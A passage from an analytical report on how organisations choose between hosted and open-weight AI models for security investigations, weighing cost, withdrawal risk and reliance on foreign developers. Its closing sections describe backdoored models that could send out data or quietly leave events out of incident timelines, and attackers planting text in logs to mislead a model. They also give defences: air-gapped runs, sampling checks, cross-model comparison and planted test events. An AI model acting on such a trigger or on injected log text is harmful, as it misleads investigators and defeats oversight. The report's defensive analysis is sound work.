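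| Cost | Subscription or usage fees | Usage fees and the provider's reviewers | Licence, servers and engineers | Servers and engineers |
| Hardware | Ordinary computer | Ordinary computer | Specialised servers | From one accelerator to dozens |
| Withdrawal risk | Provider or government can end access | Provider or government can end access | Contract can end, though a copy may keep working | Copy keeps working, though a law may forbid its use |
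| Misuse | Provider can watch and intervene | A stolen account may do harm before review | A leak would be permanent | Nobody can watch or intervene |

Verified hosted access is the obvious choice for the picture library's volunteers. Their code is public, so they have few secrets apart from unpublished flaws, and they can't afford servers. A large bank can pay for both hosted access and a local model, and it has more to lose if a provider refuses its requests or receives its customers' records.

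The hospital is the hardest case because its evidence is sensitive and its budget is small. A national response team or a group of hospitals could run one large model for many hospitals to share. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that smaller countries pool their resources regionally. The evidence would leave the hospital but go to an organisation with a duty to protect it. Whoever runs the model would need enough capacity to serve several hospitals at once, since one attacker may hit many of them in the same week.

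### Relying on a foreign developer

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had blocked its work. Hugging Face had other options, such as verified access or an American open-weight model, but the team would have had to find out during the investigation whether either was good enough.

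A Chinese developer can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to an open-weight model that users have already downloaded. According to Forkast, Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it. Hugging Face could keep running its copy whatever Zhipu did, as Airbnb could with Qwen. The user's own government may be a greater threat to continued use. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more politically exposed as a fallback than people commonly assume.

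The harder problem is hidden behaviour. A developer could train a model to work normally until a certain phrase or situation appears. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the weights, and a test will miss it unless it sets it off. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but cites no test that has found one in GLM-5.2. The House chairmen cite insecure code from some Chinese models. This is a reason for care, but the insecure code could be an accident of training.

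In an investigation, a hidden instruction might make the model send data to somebody or leave certain events out of its report. Sending data is fairly easy to prevent. The defender can run the model on computers with no internet connection, give it a copy of the logs, and give it no working passwords or permission to change other systems.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a model left 170 of 17,000 events (1%) out of its timeline. An investigator who compared 300 randomly chosen log entries with the timeline would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. But a model with a deliberate backdoor would probably omit only a few events, and if it omitted three, the chance would be about 5%.

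A defender can therefore add a second check by giving the same logs to a model from another developer and investigating any disagreement. The second model could be a smaller American one that needs only one accelerator. Before an attack, the defender can also plant invented events in old logs, including signs of Chinese state hackers, and see whether the first model reports them. These tests may miss a trigger too, but they make it less likely that one model's output will mislead the investigation. Attackers can also write text into a log to mislead any model that reads it, so the same checks are worth running when the first model is American.
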